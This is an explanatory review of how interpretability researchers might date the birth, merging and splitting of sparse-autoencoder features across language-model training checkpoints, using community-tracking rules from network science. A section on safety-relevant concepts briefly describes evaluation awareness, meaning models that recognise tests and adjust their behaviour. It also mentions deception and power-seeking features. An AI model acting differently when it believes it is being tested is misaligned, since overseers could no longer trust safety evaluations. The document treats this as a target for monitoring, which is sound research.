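# Tracking the birth, merging and splitting of internal concepts during model training

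## Features, checkpoints and the question

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many thousands of small steps. Inside a finished model, researchers can find patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a famous bridge or a security flaw in computer code. Most of these patterns are absent at the start, when the weights are random, so they must form during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that research on such patterns had mostly looked at fully trained models.

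Network scientists have studied a related problem for longer. They track communities, which are groups of nodes more densely linked to each other than to the rest of the network, as the network changes over time. They have explicit rules for when a community is born, dies, splits or merges. This raises the question of whether researchers could use similar rules to identify when a language model first forms a concept, and whether this would work for concepts that matter to safety, such as a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

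### Activations and features

As a model processes a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open research models in which this list has 512 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. A list of 512 numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. Most of the relevant studies take activations from the residual stream, the running list that every layer reads from and adds to.

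Individual neurons, the units inside a layer, often don't correspond to single concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore turned to directions in a model's activations. A direction that is active on a recognisable kind of input is called a feature, and it is the usual stand-in for a concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat an activation as a sum, so two features with directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂ give the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. They could not settle on a satisfactory definition of "feature" and worked with three candidates.

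A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, since two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but kept more when they were rare, in directions that were not all at right angles. The researchers thought it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

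The hypothesis is now in dispute. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026) disputed this view in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

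The dispute matters for tracking because a neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training. Researchers can therefore check whether what it detects has changed without having to match neurons between checkpoints. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Learned features have no fixed place, but most of the evidence on concepts during training comes from them. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder.

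### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. The list is its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the standard version, which they applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary from the activation x:

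fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list of strengths, mostly zeros, is the sparse code. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from it:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

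loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, none of which would need to mean anything.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "bridges" with direction (1, 0), "French text" with direction (0, 1) and "computer code" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same three directions, with a constant of −0.1 for each, and let b be zero. A token in a French sentence about a bridge has the activation (3.0, 1.1).

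- Bridges: 3.0 − 0.1 = 2.9.
- French text: 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0.
- Computer code: −1.8 − 0.88 − 0.1 = −2.78, which ReLU turns into 0.

The sparse code is (2.9, 1.0, 0). The decoder adds 2.9 × (1, 0) and 1.0 × (0, 1) and gets (2.9, 1.0), close to the original. The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the penalty is 3.9λ.

Three features fit into two dimensions here only because code rarely occurs together with the other two. If all three were active with strength 1, their directions would add up to (0.4, 0.2), and the encoder would output 0.3 for bridges, 0.1 for French and 0 for code.

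Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept missing from a dictionary may therefore still be in the model.

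The size of the dictionary is also the researcher's choice. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the same 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features and studied a version with 4,096 most closely. They left open whether models consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. This complicates dating the birth of a feature, because a feature that appears in a new dictionary may reflect a change in the model or only a change in how the SAE divided up the model's activations.

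Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active features per token. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used one of these, with 2.1 million features and 64 active per token. The researchers trained it on the base version of GPT-4o, then applied it to versions of the model that had been trained further. This method can show an existing feature growing stronger, but a concept that first forms in later training has no feature of its own in the SAE.

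Every feature can be described by its firing pattern (the tokens on which it is active, and how strongly) and by its decoder direction. Within a single dictionary the two are paired by construction, but they can change at different speeds during training.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a statement is true. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples and cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

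### Checkpoints and the stages of training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can run an old checkpoint like any other model, record its activations, and train an SAE or a probe on them.

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the longest, the model learns to predict text from the web, books, code and papers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example conversations and worked answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well, for example when a program confirms that a mathematical result is correct. "Post-training" covers every stage after pretraining, which produces the base model.

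The developers of the largest commercial models generally keep their checkpoints private, so most of the research relies on a few open model families. Pythia is the oldest in wide use. Biderman and colleagues trained 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights) and published 154 checkpoints for each: one at initialisation, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Models trained on the same version of the dataset read the same data in the same order, and the release includes tools to reconstruct exactly which text a model saw at each step. Consecutive late checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so if a feature is absent at one and present at the next, researchers have that much text to search for a cause.

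Pythia covers only pretraining. For later stages, the main resource is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released intermediate checkpoints and training data for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective data and a short stage on long documents. The release also includes three versions derived from the base model: one that reasons at length before answering ("Think"), one for ordinary conversation ("Instruct") and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning ("RL-Zero"). Comparing RL-Zero with the other two gives some evidence about whether a change comes from reinforcement learning or from the fine-tuning that normally precedes it.

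*Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published stages of the Swiss Apertus family as base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Reinforcement learning therefore comes before preference training, the reverse of the order in OLMo. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) announced a new suite of five small base models, of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which also come with intermediate checkpoints.

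Checkpoints cover some parts of training more densely than others. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) could draw on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Studies of post-training typically have only three or four, one per stage, so they can show that something changed during fine-tuning but not when.

Even with many checkpoints, a measurement may not show when a concept formed. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) followed a probe for truth through the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error rate fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The model clearly came to represent truth more legibly, but dating the concept from these figures requires deciding how low the error must be.

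### Concepts of safety concern

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as that it is a language model and whether it is in training, under test or in use by the public. Evaluation awareness, one part of this, is a model's representation that it is being tested rather than used. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) explains that safety tests assume behaviour under test is a guide to behaviour in ordinary use, and that this assumption fails if a model can tell the two apart and adjusts its behaviour. The paper cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

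Deception-related features are active on text involving lying, concealment, manipulation and similar behavior. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The warning applies with more force to when a feature forms. Any model trained on enough novels and court reports will need some representation of lying to predict them, so the training step at which that feature forms is no evidence of when, or whether, the model became inclined to deceive anyone.

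### What a date would be good for

The first use is to trace a concept to its source. Developers would look first at the fine-tuning data if evaluation awareness appeared only after SFT, but at the pretraining text if the base model already had it. Knowing when a concept appeared establishes only a correlation, but it helps an experimenter choose where to intervene. Biderman and colleagues made this kind of intervention when they retrained Pythia models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training and measured a reduction in gender bias. Someone who knew roughly when an unwanted feature formed could similarly change the data for that part of training and see whether the feature still appeared.

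The second use is early warning. A model may represent that it is being tested before this shows in anything it writes or does. Heidari and colleagues found that the models they studied distinguished tests from ordinary conversations internally but rarely mentioned the distinction in their answers. If the representation comes first, a developer who monitored checkpoints could learn of it while behavioural tests were still trustworthy. That order is plausible but needs evidence, and this use also depends on the feature having some influence on behaviour.

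Two features can look alike at the end of training even though one formed early and held steady while the other arrived late. A single snapshot cannot reveal this difference, but Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features have life history. And we should care* that it affects how much the model depends on each feature.

### The question in two parts

Can rules like those network scientists use to track communities detect a feature forming or breaking up? Nobody appears to have run a published community-tracking algorithm unchanged on a language model's features over training, so the comparison between the two fields is largely an inference from studies that do similar things with other methods. The comparison has four parts: what counts as the unit, what makes it the same unit later in training, how much similarity a match requires, and what distinguishes a real birth or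 split from a measurement artifact.

Can such rules also do this for concepts of safety concern? Success with common features would not show that they can. Stecher and colleagues, for instance, count a feature as alive only if it is active on at least 100 of 20,000 sampled tokens (0.5%). Features for punctuation or plural nouns could pass easily, but a feature for "this is a test of an AI system" could be fully formed and still fall short on ordinary web text, where the subject rarely comes up.

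## How communities are tracked in changing networks

A network consists of nodes and the links between them, such as scientists linked by joint papers. To follow its communities over time, researchers usually divide its history into snapshots. Each snapshot records the network at one moment, or all the links observed in one period, and corresponds to a checkpoint in the training of a model. As He, Tajeuna and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparative Study of Different Approaches for Tracking Communities*, point out, most tracking methods then detect first and match afterwards:

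1. Run a community-detection algorithm on each snapshot separately.
2. Compare the communities in one snapshot with those in the next, usually by the members they share.
3. Match two communities if their similarity passes a threshold.
4. Label what happened from the number of matches and the sizes of the groups.

### The eight events

The labels are largely standard. Rossetti and Cazabet (2017), in *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks*, list eight:

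- **Birth:** a new community appears.
- **Death:** a community vanishes, and all its nodes lose their membership.
- **Growth:** new nodes join.
- **Contraction:** some nodes leave.
- **Merge:** two or more communities become one.
- **Split:** one community becomes two or more.
- **Continue:** a community stays unchanged.
- **Resurgence:** a community vanishes for a while and then returns as it was, as a seasonal group might.

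These definitions assume we can tell whether a later community is the same as an earlier one. Rossetti and Cazabet compare this problem to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and conclude that any answer is partly arbitrary. The choice affects how old a community is after a merge. Under one convention, one of the old communities survives and absorbs the others, so the merged community is as old as the survivor. Under another, all the old communities end and a new one begins at the merge.

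### Three sets of rules

Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, tracked joint papers among more than 30,000 authors over 142 months and phone calls among more than 4 million people over 52 weeks. They detected communities by clique percolation. A clique is a set of k nodes all linked to each other, and two cliques are adjacent if they share k − 1 nodes. A community is made up of all the cliques that can be reached from one another through chains of adjacent cliques. A person can belong to several communities at once.

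To match two consecutive snapshots, Palla and colleagues pooled their links in a joint network and detected communities there too. Extra links can only make clique-percolation communities grow or merge, so every community from either snapshot lies inside exactly one joint community. If a joint community contains one community from each snapshot, the two match. If it contains more, the researchers match pairs in descending order of their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either group:

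J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This procedure has no matching threshold, so two groups that share only one member can match. In the last step, the researcher must assign the event labels by hand (Saganowski, Bródka and Kazienko, 2016, *Community Evolution*).

Palla and colleagues also used the Jaccard overlap to compare each community with its later states. Small communities lasted longest when their membership hardly changed, but large ones did when members kept coming and going. The researchers liken the large ones to a school, which persists after all its original pupils and teachers have left. A lineage (a chain of matched communities) can therefore be continuous from one snapshot to the next even though its first and last communities have no members in common.

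Greene, Doyle and Cunningham (2011), in *Tracking the Evolution of Communities in Dynamic Social Networks*, an extended version of a 2010 conference paper, added an explicit threshold, θ. They compare each new community with the "front" of every existing lineage, meaning the community most recently added to it, and match the two if their Jaccard overlap exceeds θ. A community may match several others in either direction. The labels follow from the matches:

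- A new community that matches no front is a birth.
- If it matches several fronts, those lineages merge and share one history from then on.
- If several new communities match one front, the lineage splits, and each branch keeps the earlier history.
- A lineage expands or contracts if its size changes significantly, for example by more than 10%.
- A lineage dies once it has gone d snapshots in a row without a match.

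Greene and colleagues tried values of θ from 0.1 to 0.5 and set d to 3. Their rules need only a list of each community's members, so they work with any detection algorithm. The more recent *Knowledge transfer, knowledge gaps, and knowledge silos in citation networks* (the citation-network study) tracks research fields using the same fronts and many-to-many matches.

Jaccard overlap has a blind spot when groups differ greatly in size. If a group of 10 joins a group of 90, its overlap with the resulting group of 100 is only 0.1, although all its members are there. Saganowski (2011), in *Analysis of Social Group Dynamics*, gave this as a reason to measure overlap in both directions. Bródka, Saganowski and Kazienko (2012), in *GED*, built their Group Evolution Discovery method on this idea. Their measure is the inclusion of one group in another:

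I(G₁, G₂) = (|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁|) × (importance of the shared members / importance of all members of G₁)

The first factor is the share of G₁'s members who are also in G₂. The second gives more weight to central members. A member's importance within G₁ rises with the strength of the links they receive and with the importance of the people at the other end. For an earlier group G₁ and a later group G₂, the method compares I(G₁, G₂) with a threshold α and I(G₂, G₁) with a threshold β:

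- If both inclusions pass, the group continues, or shrinks or grows if its size has changed.
- If only I(G₂, G₁) passes and G₂ is no larger than G₁, then G₂ is a piece of G₁. The earlier group has split if there are several such pieces and shrunk if there is one.
- If only I(G₁, G₂) passes and G₂ is no smaller than G₁, then G₂ has taken in G₁. This is a merge if G₂ has taken in several groups and growth if it has taken in one.
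- A group forms if its inclusions with every group in the previous snapshot are below 10% in both directions, and it dissolves if the same holds for the next snapshot.

(The printed rule for a split counts the predecessors of G₂, which conflicts with the paper's own definition of a split as one group with several successors.)

Bródka and colleagues recommend setting α and β between 50% and 100%. They based the 10% limit on the average group size and intuition. They tested the method on emails between 5,845 university addresses, divided into fourteen overlapping 90-day periods. Raising both thresholds from 50% to 100% reduced the number of splits from 517 to 257 and merges from 398 to 173.

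The number of births stayed at 122 throughout, because births depend only on the 10% rule. Other choices changed it a great deal, even though the emails were the same. An older method by Asur and colleagues, which counts a birth only if none of the group's members was present in the previous snapshot, found 18 births among the same groups. Bródka and colleagues found 39 when they kept their own rules but detected communities with the Louvain algorithm, which puts each address in exactly one group.

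### One change, several descriptions

For example, suppose group A has ten members. In the next snapshot, group B contains six of them and nobody else, while group C contains the other four and six newcomers. A and B share 6 of their 10 combined members, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6. A and C share 4 of 16, an overlap of 0.25.

At a threshold of 0.5, the rules of Greene and colleagues match A only with B, so A continues as B, 40% smaller, and C counts as a birth. At a threshold of 0.2, A matches both B and C, so A has split, and C's history now goes back to when A first appeared.

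The measure matters as much as the threshold. He and colleagues describe methods that divide the number of shared members by the size of the larger or smaller group. The table gives both values for the example, along with the inclusions that Bródka and colleagues use, calculated as if all members were equally important.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.60 | 0.25 |
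| Shared members ÷ larger group | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shared members ÷ smaller group | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Inclusion of A in the later group | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Inclusion of the later group in A | 1.00 | 0.16 |

At a threshold of 0.3, C counts as a birth under Jaccard overlap but as part of a split under either of the next two measures, so a threshold means little without the measure it applies to.

Some rules leave communities unlabelled. With α and β at 50%, the method of Bródka and colleagues labels A as shrinking into B but gives C no label, because an inclusion of 16% is too low for a match and too high for a birth. The rules of Asur and colleagues, as Saganowski writes them out, label nothing in this example. A does not continue because B is not identical to it, C is not born because it has four old members, and a split would require more than half of C's members to come from A.

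### Unstable communities

All these rules take the detected communities as given, but detection is often unstable. Rossetti and Cazabet report an experiment in which Aynaud and Guillaume removed one node from a co-authorship network of 9,377 nodes and reran three common algorithms. About 500, 2,000 or 3,000 nodes changed community, depending on the algorithm. A network usually has many divisions that score almost equally well, and a tiny change can make an algorithm switch from one to another. A matching rule would then record births and splits even though the network had barely changed.

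Hopcroft, Khan and colleagues (2004), in *Tracking evolving communities in large linked networks*, dealt with this by tracking only communities that survive small changes to the data. They used about 250,000 papers, mostly in computer science, from the CiteSeer database. Their algorithm starts with each paper in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, with closeness measured by shared references, to produce a tree of nested clusters.

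The researchers built 45 such trees, each time leaving out a random 5% of the papers. They then looked for the best counterpart of each cluster C in the first tree among the clusters C′ of every other tree, using this measure:

match(C, C′) = min(|C ∩ C′| / |C|, |C ∩ C′| / |C′|)

The match between two clusters is the number of papers they share divided by the size of the larger cluster. A perfectly stable cluster would score about 0.95, since each tree lacks a different 5% of the papers. The average best match was only about 0.4, for both small and large clusters.

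Hopcroft and colleagues called a cluster a "natural community" if its best match exceeded a value p in at least a fraction f of the trees. They set f to 0.6 and p to 0.7, or 0.5 for clusters of more than 1,000 papers. About 5% of the clusters with at least 100 papers passed (170 of roughly 3,500), and these corresponded to recognisable research topics.

They then tested whether natural communities could be tracked. They chose 18 from the 2001 data, with about 3,200 papers in total, and compared the papers available by 1998 with the full set. For each date they ran ten clusterings and set both f and p to 0.8. Most of the 1998 communities had a match of at least 0.7 in 2001. They could not have detected deaths, because they had selected communities that existed in 2001.

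Two new communities appeared, one on wireless networks and one on quantum algorithms and communication. In 1998 the early wireless papers belonged to two broader communities on network systems, which together contained 367 papers. About 60 more wireless papers arrived over the next three years, and by 2001 the old and new wireless papers formed their own community. Hopcroft and colleagues describe this as the emergence of a community, but it could equally count as a split under a rule based on shared members.

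The stability test removes many accidental clusters, but it probably also delays the recorded birth of some communities. A young community is likely to be small and loosely connected, so it may fail the test for some time after it has begun to form.

### Three families of method

Another remedy is to let the detection algorithm use more than one snapshot. Rossetti and Cazabet sort tracking methods into three families by how much of the network's history each method uses.

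*Instant-optimal* methods find the best communities in each snapshot separately, then match them across snapshots. The methods of Palla, Greene, Bródka, Hopcroft and their colleagues are all of this type. Researchers can use any existing detection algorithm and process the snapshots in parallel, but the detection step does not discourage accidental changes between snapshots.

*Temporal trade-off* methods take the past into account when they divide the present network. Some of them minimise a weighted sum:

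cost = w × (snapshot cost) + (1 − w) × (history cost)

The snapshot cost measures how badly a division fits the current network, and the history cost measures how far it departs from the previous division. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a lower w gives smoother histories. Because each division depends on the one before, the communities can drift far from what the current network would support.

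*Cross-time* methods examine all snapshots together. One approach links each node to its own copies in neighbouring snapshots, then detects communities in the combined network. This avoids the instability that comes from detecting communities separately in each snapshot. However, cross-time methods need the whole history in advance, and many fix the number of communities or cannot represent merges and splits.

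The choice of method family can also affect when a community's birth is dated. The formula for trade-off methods implies that a new community appears only once its better fit outweighs the penalty for departing from the past, which favours late dates. A cross-time method can use later snapshots to recognise a community while it is still faint, which favours early dates. In a benchmark by Granell and colleagues, cited by Saganowski and colleagues, methods that use several snapshots were more accurate than those that analyse each snapshot separately, but the benchmark covered only a few methods.

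### Tangled lineages

Low thresholds keep lineages going through rapid change, but they also connect groups that have little in common. Greene and colleagues applied their method to the calls of about four million mobile phone users over 24 weeks, divided into six snapshots. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the number of lineages from 2.9 million to 2.0 million and raised the share that appeared in more than one snapshot from 9.7% to 46.4%.

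Some of the additional matches were probably spurious. Most communities in these data had ten members or fewer, and the average user belonged to about 2.5 of them. Two groups of five that share two people have a Jaccard overlap of 0.25, which is enough to match at a threshold of 0.2. A couple's family and their circle of friends could therefore end up in one lineage.

Once communities can have several matches, lineages branch and rejoin. In the test by Bródka and colleagues, the method of Asur and colleagues labelled 703 of 1,526 events as merges and 686 as splits. In 128 cases it gave the same pair of groups more than one label, most often both "split" and "merge". Rossetti and Cazabet define a community's life cycle as a branching graph that begins with its own birth and the births of any communities that later merged into it, so a community with many ancestors has many starting dates rather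 than a single birth date.

Small overlaps can also arise by chance, so *Bank-Firm Credit Network in Japan* (the credit-network study) links communities from consecutive years only if they share more members than chance would produce, given their sizes.

### Gaps between snapshots

The time between snapshots affects how much overlap to expect. If a group keeps its size but replaces a fraction r of its members, the Jaccard overlap between its old and new states is (1 − r) / (1 + r). It is 0.67 when 20% of members change, 0.54 when 30% do and 0.33 when half do. With a matching threshold of 0.5, the lineage breaks once a third of the members have changed between snapshots. The same group could have an unbroken history in monthly snapshots but appear to die and be reborn in yearly ones.

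Longer periods contain more links, which makes detection steadier. Greene and colleagues combined weekly phone records into four-week snapshots for this reason. However, longer periods also make the date of every event less precise. *On community structure in complex networks* (Cherifi, Palla and colleagues, 2019) singles out rapid change, noise and widely spaced data as the conditions that make tracking hard.

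A community may also disappear from a snapshot and later return. Bródka et al. treat this as the death of one group and the birth of another. Greene et al. end a lineage only when its community has been missing for d snapshots in a row, so with d set to 3, the lineage survives a gap of up to two snapshots. He et al. describe other methods that can resume a lineage after a gap of any length, because they compare communities across all snapshots.

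### Tests with planted events

Real networks rarely come with a record of when their communities formed. Hopcroft and colleagues could only check that their results fit what was known about computer science. Saganowski counted a method as accurate if it found many pairs of groups with shared members, but finding many such pairs does not show that the matches or labels were right.

Greene and colleagues therefore generated artificial networks in which they had planted the events themselves. Each had 15,000 nodes and ten snapshots, and 20% of memberships changed at random at every step. There were four kinds of history:

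- 10% of the communities were hidden in each snapshot after the first.
- 40 communities grew or shrank by 25%.
- 40 communities were born and 40 died at each step.
- 40 communities split and 40 pairs merged at each step.

The researchers produced each kind in three versions, which differed in the amount of overlap and the number of links between communities. They scored the results by normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the recovered groups are identical to the planted ones and near 0 when they are unrelated. This score compares memberships, so it does not directly test whether the method labelled or dated events correctly.

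In the version without overlapping communities, a threshold of 0.1 gave almost perfect scores for hidden communities and for growth and contraction. In a further test, Greene and colleagues moved between 5% and 50% of the nodes at every step, and scores at the 0.1 threshold dipped slightly only at 50%. When 30% or more of the nodes moved, a threshold of 0.5 did worse than pooling all the snapshots and ignoring time. The formula above explains most of this, since 30% turnover leaves an expected overlap of 0.54, just above the threshold, even if detection is perfect.

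Low thresholds were probably safe here because each node belonged to one of several hundred communities and nodes that moved scattered among the rest, so unrelated communities seldom shared many members. When every node belonged to about three communities, the best threshold depended on the type of event. High thresholds worked well for hidden communities and for growth and contraction, while low ones gave the best scores for merges and splits.

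## When two features at different checkpoints count as the same

Community tracking can match groups across snapshots just by counting the members they share, because a member such as a paper or a phone number is the same in every snapshot. A language model has no such obvious members, so before applying any rule for births or splits, a researcher has to choose what counts as a node, what counts as a group, and how to recognise each at a later checkpoint.

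### The choice of unit

One option is to treat a feature as the set of tokens on which it is active. The tokens are the nodes and the feature is the community. A researcher can run the same text through every checkpoint, so the nodes never change and the overlap measures used for communities apply directly. Suppose a feature is active on 120 tokens at one checkpoint and a feature at the next is active on 150, with 90 tokens in common. Their Jaccard overlap is 90 / 180 = 0.5. The later feature covers 75% of the earlier one's tokens, and the earlier feature covers 60% of the later one's.

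Stecher and colleagues already compute a ratio of this kind, the share of one feature's tokens on which another feature is also active. This is the inclusion measure of Bródka and colleagues without the weights for importance, but they use it to find narrow features nested inside broader ones, not to match features over time. Features also differ from social groups in how much they overlap. The SAEs used by Stecher and colleagues keep 32 features active on each token, so each token belongs to 32 groups, while nodes in the most overlapping test networks of Greene and colleagues belonged to about three.

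A second option is to treat a concept as a cluster of features that tend to be active together. This has some appeal for a concept such as "someone is testing me", which may be spread over several narrow features. But each new SAE has its own list of features, so a researcher must match features between checkpoints before matching clusters, and any mistakes in the first step carry over into the second.

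Groups are easier to follow when the nodes have fixed labels. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) uses image classes as nodes. Its method, GRAPHIC, trains a simple classifier on one layer's activations to reproduce the network's predictions. Each link records how often this classifier mistakes images of one class for another. The method then looks for communities, which are groups of classes with more confusion among them than a random graph with similar totals would have.

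Fröhlich and colleagues applied this to a network learning to sort images into 100 classes. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), its accuracy was 3%, and it assigned many kinds of images to "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". By epoch 26, accuracy was 55% and the classes had formed recognisable groups such as humans, trees and animals. By epoch 71, accuracy was 70%, and there were more groups and less confusion between them. The researchers compared these graphs mainly by eye. Since the classes stay the same throughout, the rules of Greene and colleagues or Bródka and colleagues could be applied to such graphs unchanged, and would probably record some splits between epochs 26 and 71. But because the list of classes is fixed in advance, the method cannot discover a concept outside it.

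In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) built graphs of OLMo 3 7B at three checkpoints (the untrained model, step 471,000 and step 1.41 million), using the 4,096 coordinates of its residual stream as nodes. At each checkpoint, they recorded activations on 1,000 pieces of text, linked each coordinate to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly, and detected communities with the Leiden algorithm.

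Each layer had between 6 and 87 communities at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. In all 32 layers of the untrained model, the communities explained more about how the layer transforms its input than random groups of the same sizes did. The presence of communities therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Training did change how the communities related to the model's computation. In the untrained model, coordinates that bridged several communities were not reliably amplified more than others. At the two later checkpoints, the difference in amplification was reliable in 14 and then 24 of the 32 layers.

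Individual neurons also have fixed labels, and Shone and Dunlap's results make them look more suitable as units. But a fixed label does not determine which concept the neuron represents. Cammarata's neuron went from "iy" to "do it yourself", and someone would still have to decide when one concept ended and the next began.

Most studies of concepts during training use SAE features as their units. They have four main ways of deciding which features are the same.

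### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

The most direct method is to train a new SAE at each checkpoint and then look for pairs of similar features. Stecher and colleagues measure similarity by the correlation between firing patterns. For a feature u at one checkpoint and a feature v at the next:

r(u, v) = Σₛ (aᵤ(s) − āᵤ)(aᵥ(s) − āᵥ) / (‖aᵤ − āᵤ‖ · ‖aᵥ − āᵥ‖)

Here aᵤ(s) is the strength of feature u on token s, āᵤ is its average strength, and the sum runs over the same 20,000 tokens at both checkpoints. The correlation is 1 if the two strengths rise and fall together in exact proportion, and around 0 if they are unrelated. An algorithm picks the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total correlation, and the researchers accept a pair if its correlation r is at least 0.5. An unmatched feature counts as a birth if it is from the later checkpoint and as a death if it is from the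 earlier one.

Subtracting the averages matters for features that are active on many tokens. Suppose two unrelated features are each active with strength 1 on a random 90% of tokens. Their similarity is 0 with the subtraction, but without it would be 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9, which looks like an excellent match.

This rule assumes that two SAEs trained on an unchanged model would find much the same features, which is only partly true. It also assumes that every feature has at most one successor. The invented correlations below, between two features at one checkpoint and two at the next, show what happens when a feature has more than one successor.

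| | Later feature B₁ | Later feature B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature A₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Earlier feature A₂ | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The one-to-one rule pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because this gives a total of 1.4 rather than 0.9, so A₁ is not paired with its closest counterpart, B₁. If each earlier feature were matched to its closest counterpart, both would be matched to B₁, which looks like a merge. Under a many-to-many rule like that of Greene and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.5, A₁ also splits into B₁ and B₂.

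The choice of matching rule may seldom matter in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matched each SAE feature to its closest counterpart, then repeated the analysis with one-to-one pairs. The two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978. However, the paper compared SAEs from different training runs. The two rules might disagree more often between distant checkpoints, where real splits and merges are more likely.

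Other researchers match features by decoder direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. Exactly opposite directions also score 1, even though they push the activation in opposite ways. Under the paper's stricter test, two features count as shared only if separate matchings of the encoders and of the decoders both pair them, and both similarities exceed 0.7.

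That test needs a minimum similarity because one-to-one matching finds the best available partner for a feature, however poor the match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the encoder and decoder matchings can agree for many features even though far fewer are closely aligned.

Two features can also match partially. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give each feature a mass proportional to its average squared strength. They then divide the mass of each feature in one dictionary among the features of the other, so that each receiving feature gets a total equal to its own mass. The procedure favours pairs with similar firing patterns, and an extra term spreads the mass a little.

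Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a single fixed model. In one pair of SAEs, both dictionaries had a feature for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly all of one feature's mass (98.75%) went to the other, but it made up only 54.76% of the other's mass. These two percentages resemble the two-way inclusion measure of Bródka and colleagues. The SAE comparison method could probably be extended to successive checkpoints, where it would allow for partial splits and merges without forcing every feature into a pair.

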